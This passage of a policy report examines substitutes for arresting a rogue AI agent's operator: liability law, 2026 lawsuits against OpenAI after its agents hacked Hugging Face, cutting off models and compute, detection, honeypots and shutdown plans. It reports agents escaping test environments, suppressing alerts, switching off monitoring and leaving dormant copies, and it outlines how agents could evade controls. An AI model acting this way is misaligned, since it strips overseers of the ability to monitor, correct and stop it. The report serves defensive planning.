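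Defenders don't need an extradition, a trial or proof of guilt before they delete software. But the owners of the computers it runs on have rights, so police would still need permission to change files on those computers, as they did against Coreflood in 2011.

Deleting every copy that defenders find also doesn't guarantee that the model is gone. If its weights are public, anybody can start it again, just as anybody can still build a botnet from Mirai's code. Even if the weights are secret, defenders can't easily confirm that no copy remains. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because developers make many copies of a model during training. Gruetzemacher warns that an agent under attack might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. If defenders reconnect the networks before finding those copies, the agent can start spreading again.

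## What could do the work of an arrest?

No single measure does everything an arrest does. Courts can order a company to stop its agents, and AI and cloud companies can cut off agents that use their services. Neither works against an agent that runs openly available weights on stolen machines, and the measures meant for that case are mostly proposals.

### Why hacking laws fit badly

A criminal who tells an agent to break into a company is as guilty as one who types the commands himself. Police could arrest the man behind the dental clinic's botnet under existing law, but cases where nobody told the agent to attack are harder.

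Hacking offences usually require intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One provision covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, prosecutors have to show that the accused intended to gain access and knew he had no permission. Software can't stand trial, and no human chose Hugging Face as a target. A company can commit crimes through its employees, but a prosecutor has to find an employee who meant the break-in to happen.

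American courts sometimes treat deliberately ignoring a danger the same as knowing about it. A prosecutor could point to OpenAI's decision in June to let the test continue after the first warning, but that was two weeks before the attack on another company. The argument would be much stronger against a developer that discovered a break-in and left its agents running.

OpenAI wrote in August that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If no human directed the July attack, nobody intended it, but a developer that has read OpenAI's statement will struggle to claim that the next attack was unforeseeable.

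Civil liability usually doesn't require intent. A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it was careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI agents to dogs, whose owners have to answer for a bite: "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.'" (Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*). One argument for applying strict liability to AI developers is that outsiders can rarely tell which precaution a developer neglected. But it would also apply to bodies such as AISI, whose agents misbehaved during tests meant to find these dangers.

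Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers to treat agents as tools. If a tool does what somebody told it to do, he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That reasoning settles the dental clinic's case but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI told its agents to hack only the test targets. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he has also suggested developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking others. Even that rule wouldn't cover the agent that tried to break out of a spreadsheet exercise in May, because nobody had told it to hack anything.

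### What followed the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face decided not to go to court, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), so public authorities acted instead. Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that in early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls. A coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was under control. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

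In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). In November, two other senators asked the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents. These inquiries can embarrass a company and help bring about new laws, but they can't punish anybody.

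The FTC, which enforces American consumer law, has more power. It took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It is examining whether AI companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, for example by misleading the public about their products. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and plans to question senior executives. The investigation also covers METR, which examined the Hugging Face attack as an outside organization, according to Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*.

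Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). Eight other states had sued OpenAI by October, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users.

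All of these actions are civil. No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone with a crime over the incidents, and by late November no court or agency had imposed a penalty for them.

The penalties could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control of agents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, each would owe $44 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is asking a judge to order better monitoring and more secure test environments, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

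So far the law has worked best as a way to get the kind of information police would get from a suspect. According to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told state investigators about more than 80. But companies may record fewer incidents if they expect a fine for each one they record.

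A court order can also take the place of an operator's decision to stop, but it takes longer. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued four months later. The order would bind only the companies it names. OpenAI can shut down models that run on its own computers, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't shut down other people's copies, even if a judge orders it to.

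### Cutting off access to the model

The company that runs an agent's model can stop the agent without going to court. The agent then can't repair a damaged network or plan its next step, so for agents that depend on one company's model, this does more than most arrests. AISI stopped its agents on the day it noticed them misbehaving.

Stopping an agent also requires acting on the warning. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and used an outside chatbot. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. An automatic stop would have ended the run two hours earlier, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

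The agents may also interfere with the warnings. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A monitor run on separate machines that the agents can't reach would be safer.

Outside customers are harder to supervise. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. AI did 80–90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anthropic could detect the group because the attackers depended on its model. But determined people can get around a provider's controls. In covert tests in the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes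 for Congress, triggered refusals and account suspensions on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, but still got usable information for planning an attack from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

The main objection is that an agent can switch to another model. Attackers who compromised Mexican government bodies and water utilities combined OpenAI's models with Claude, so neither company saw the whole operation. An agent's instructions and notes take up little space, and a different model can continue from them. The dental clinic's entire control system fit in three small text files. To stop such an agent, every provider would have to refuse it.

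Refusing to serve an agent might work for now against the most capable ones, because only a few companies offer models that can handle long, difficult tasks. An agent that all of them refused would have to use an openly available model and would probably become less capable. Refusal becomes less effective as open models improve. Anthropic also warns that agents could steal people's login details to use commercial AI services, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The provider could cancel each stolen account, but the agent could regain access by stealing another.

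### Shutting off rented compute

Cloud companies can switch off a rented machine whatever model is running on it, including one with published weights. This takes the place of arresting a supplier, such as the man who ran hosting for LockBit. Checking customers' identities comes closer to an arrest, because it connects each machine to a person police can question.

Such checks are already an obstacle to autonomous replication. But an agent could avoid them by using an account stolen from a customer who has already passed, or, if it had money, by paying somebody to open one. Bulletproof hosts may not check at all.

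Rules that apply only to large customers would miss many agents. One processor is enough to run a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B, and at $2 an hour it costs about $1,500 a month. A threshold of $10,000 a month might catch a large cluster, but an agent could divide the cluster among several accounts.

Payment companies offer another point of control. Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent could cover its costs by selling its services on a freelancing website. The website could check the identity of the people it pays, as banks do, and freeze suspicious earnings.

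In January 2025 there was still reason to hope that a shortage of compute would contain the most capable models, because OpenAI's o3 could cost thousands of dollars per task to run. Salib (2025), in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, doubted that the smartest systems would stay that expensive, but wrote that if they did, it would be difficult for them to copy themselves and they might be easier to shut down.

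In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 25 billion parameters without a data centre, by connecting 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced well under one word per second, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. At half a word per second, an agent would need about five and a half hours to write 10,000 words of reasoning and code.

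Kimwolf, the botnet that spread through home networks, infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes of this kind. Working in groups of 15, they could in principle run more than 130,000 slow copies. The real number would be lower because boxes in different homes exchange data more slowly than boxes on one desk.

In another test, the researchers released an AI agent on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. With a larger model, GLM-5.2, it reached all eight in four of five trials, but the researchers had left the devices without passwords. Anthropic estimates that small models could do as well by the end of 2026. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois pointed out that nobody had independently verified the work, and he considers human criminals using AI the bigger current threat, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*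 (2026). If Anthropic is right, cloud companies could cut an agent off from its fastest machines, but it could keep running slowly on household devices that nobody rents or watches.

### Detecting and luring hostile agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose ways to find agents that nobody has reported. Every machine in a conventional botnet runs the same program, so one recognisable feature can expose them all. But an agent can write new code for each victim, and its copies can behave differently even if they use the same model. Agents may also split an attack among several AI services or hide among the legitimate agents that companies already use.

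Small improvements in detection can stop many more attacks because an attacker has to go unnoticed at every step. In April 2026, AISI reported that two models had completed a simulated network intrusion of 32 steps. Suppose defenders have the same independent chance of catching the attacker at each step, and that catching it ends the attack. If the chance is 2%, the attacker gets through 0.98³², or about 52%, of the time. Raising the chance to 5% cuts that to 0.95³², or about 19%. The calculation is too optimistic if nobody acts on the alert, as happened at OpenAI in June.

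Defenders' most direct substitute for questioning a suspect is an agent honeypot, a decoy system that attracts hostile agents and records what they do. Researchers already use honeypots against booters. In the Hugging Face attack, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names or files suggested links to ExploitGym or a similar test, so a fake dataset with a similar name might have caught them early. Such bait works only if defenders can guess what an agent will look for, and a more careful agent might recognise the trap.

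Another proposal is to give legitimate agents a digital identifier that they would have to show to power companies, water utilities and other critical services. If most legitimate agents carried one, obviously automated traffic without an identifier would stand out, though a hostile agent could still steal an identifier or pretend to be a human visitor. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to agree on a common standard before companies settle on incompatible ones.

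They also propose an exchange through which AI companies, cloud companies and governments would share warnings about hostile agents. This would help with agents that switch providers, because a company that closed an agent's account could warn the others. The exchange would need rules on whose warnings to trust, since a false alarm could cut off an innocent customer from every provider at once.

Spreading also leaves traces. Anthropic's researchers expect large file transfers and unusual traffic between devices that share an AI model. An agent that spreads slowly would be harder to notice, and its traffic might look like a household streaming films, though few TV boxes need to send several gigabytes to another home.

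Defenders can use detection to decide where to apply the other measures, but it doesn't stop an agent by itself. It could also replace some of the evidence that police get from an arrested operator. Apart from ordinary honeypots and security monitoring, most of this is still a research agenda.

### Plans for losing control

If an agent has spread widely, defenders will have to decide how much damage they are willing to do to stop it. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, depending on severity. He separates hostile incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which control fails because systems interact too quickly or in unexpected ways.

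| Class | Response to a hostile system | Response to an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at checkpoints |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, international coordination | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, emergency limits on compute |
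| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and allow a quick restart, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices crash. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install these now with little political difficulty. OpenAI's two-hour delay in September is a good reason to start with Class 0. He recommends deliberate escalation against a hostile system. Officials would have to authorise it and keep it in place until they had removed the threat.

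He divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment takes away what the system needs, such as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Neutralisation removes the system itself before anybody restores those resources. An arrested operator stays in custody while police clean the machines, but a contained agent may start again once the network is back. Neutralisation is therefore the closest equivalent to keeping an operator in custody, and it is the part defenders have practised least on agents.

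The division between hostile and accidental incidents may be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents coordinated without being told to, which is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident, but they also worked around OpenAI's barriers, which looks hostile. He acknowledges that the categories can overlap, but officials might have only hours to choose between an automatic stop and a long confrontation. His framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it applies only after somebody has established what is happening. He designed it for global catastrophes, which the incidents of 2026 were not.

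In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work, and grade how ready each technology is. A high grade means there is no technical obstacle, and a low grade means there is no working prototype. They give high grades to tracking shipments of AI processors, inspecting data centres, and restricting what data centres do, for example with kill switches. They give low grades to location tracking built into the processors and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers.

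The grades are highest for the places that hold most of the powerful processors. An agent on TV boxes would be in the consumer category, which is among the least ready. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but say this may be impossible if advanced models have spread widely or dangerous work no longer needs much compute. The grades also don't measure whether governments would agree to the measures. Governments would have to cooperate across borders, and the researchers concede that the measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems exist would require much more intrusive measures, which might not work.

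In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse. The five include the release of catastrophically dangerous models and the release of autonomous ones. He argues that governments should restrict the training of such models, because training one needs far more processors than running it. This would serve the same purpose as arresting a malware developer before he sells his kits, but it would not contain a model that is already public. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows when the point of no return will come.

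### Extreme options

A 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, cited by Gruetzemacher, examines three ways to stop an AI system that has escaped control worldwide: using specialised AI tools against it, shutting down the internet, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. All three aim to stop the adversary from acting at all by force, as an arrest does with one person.

Specialised AI tools would find and disable the escaped copies. The Emotet uninstall was a simple version of this. But copies of an agent may have no common command channel, so the tools might have to break into each machine. Their makers would also have to be sure they could stop the tools.

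Shutting down the internet would prevent copies from spreading or coordinating across it, but dormant copies would survive. The internet has no single off switch, so governments would have to order their own providers to disconnect, and any country that refused would remain a refuge. The shutdown would also hamper defenders, who distribute security updates over the same networks.

An electromagnetic pulse of this kind comes from a nuclear weapon detonated above the atmosphere and can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. One detonation would destroy some of the machines on which copies run, but copies outside that area would survive. It would also destroy equipment that people need to stay alive. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, so a government would need to be nearly certain that the agent would do more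 harm than the pulse.

He argues that governments can make the less extreme measures more usable by preparing for them, for example with stocks of food and medicine and backup power. Officials who know that people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. The same preparations would help in an ordinary power failure, so they are worth making even if no agent ever escapes.

### Substitutes for each function

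The table lists the six things a botnet's operator does, and then two other effects of an arrest. "Tried" means someone has used the substitute in a real case, whether or not it worked.

| Function | Substitute when there is no operator to arrest | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the damage | The AI company cuts off the model | Tried | Agents with their own copy of the weights |
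| | Isolating and cleaning all copies together | Proposed | Dormant copies; permission in each country |
| Choosing new methods | Restricting the training and release of dangerous models | Proposed | Models that are already public |
| Holding keys and passwords | Capturing a copy with an agent honeypot | Proposed | Agents that recognise the trap or delete their notes |
| Paying suppliers | Cloud shut-offs, identity checks, frozen accounts | Tried against criminals | Stolen machines |
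| Keeping partners' trust | None for copies that need no partners | Missing | |
| Deciding to stop | A court order to the developer | Tried; no ruling yet | Agents that no developer can switch off |
| Giving police evidence | Subpoenas and preserved logs | Tried | Agents that keep no logs or delete them |
| Frightening others | Civil liability for developers | Tried; no penalty yet | People who release agents anonymously |
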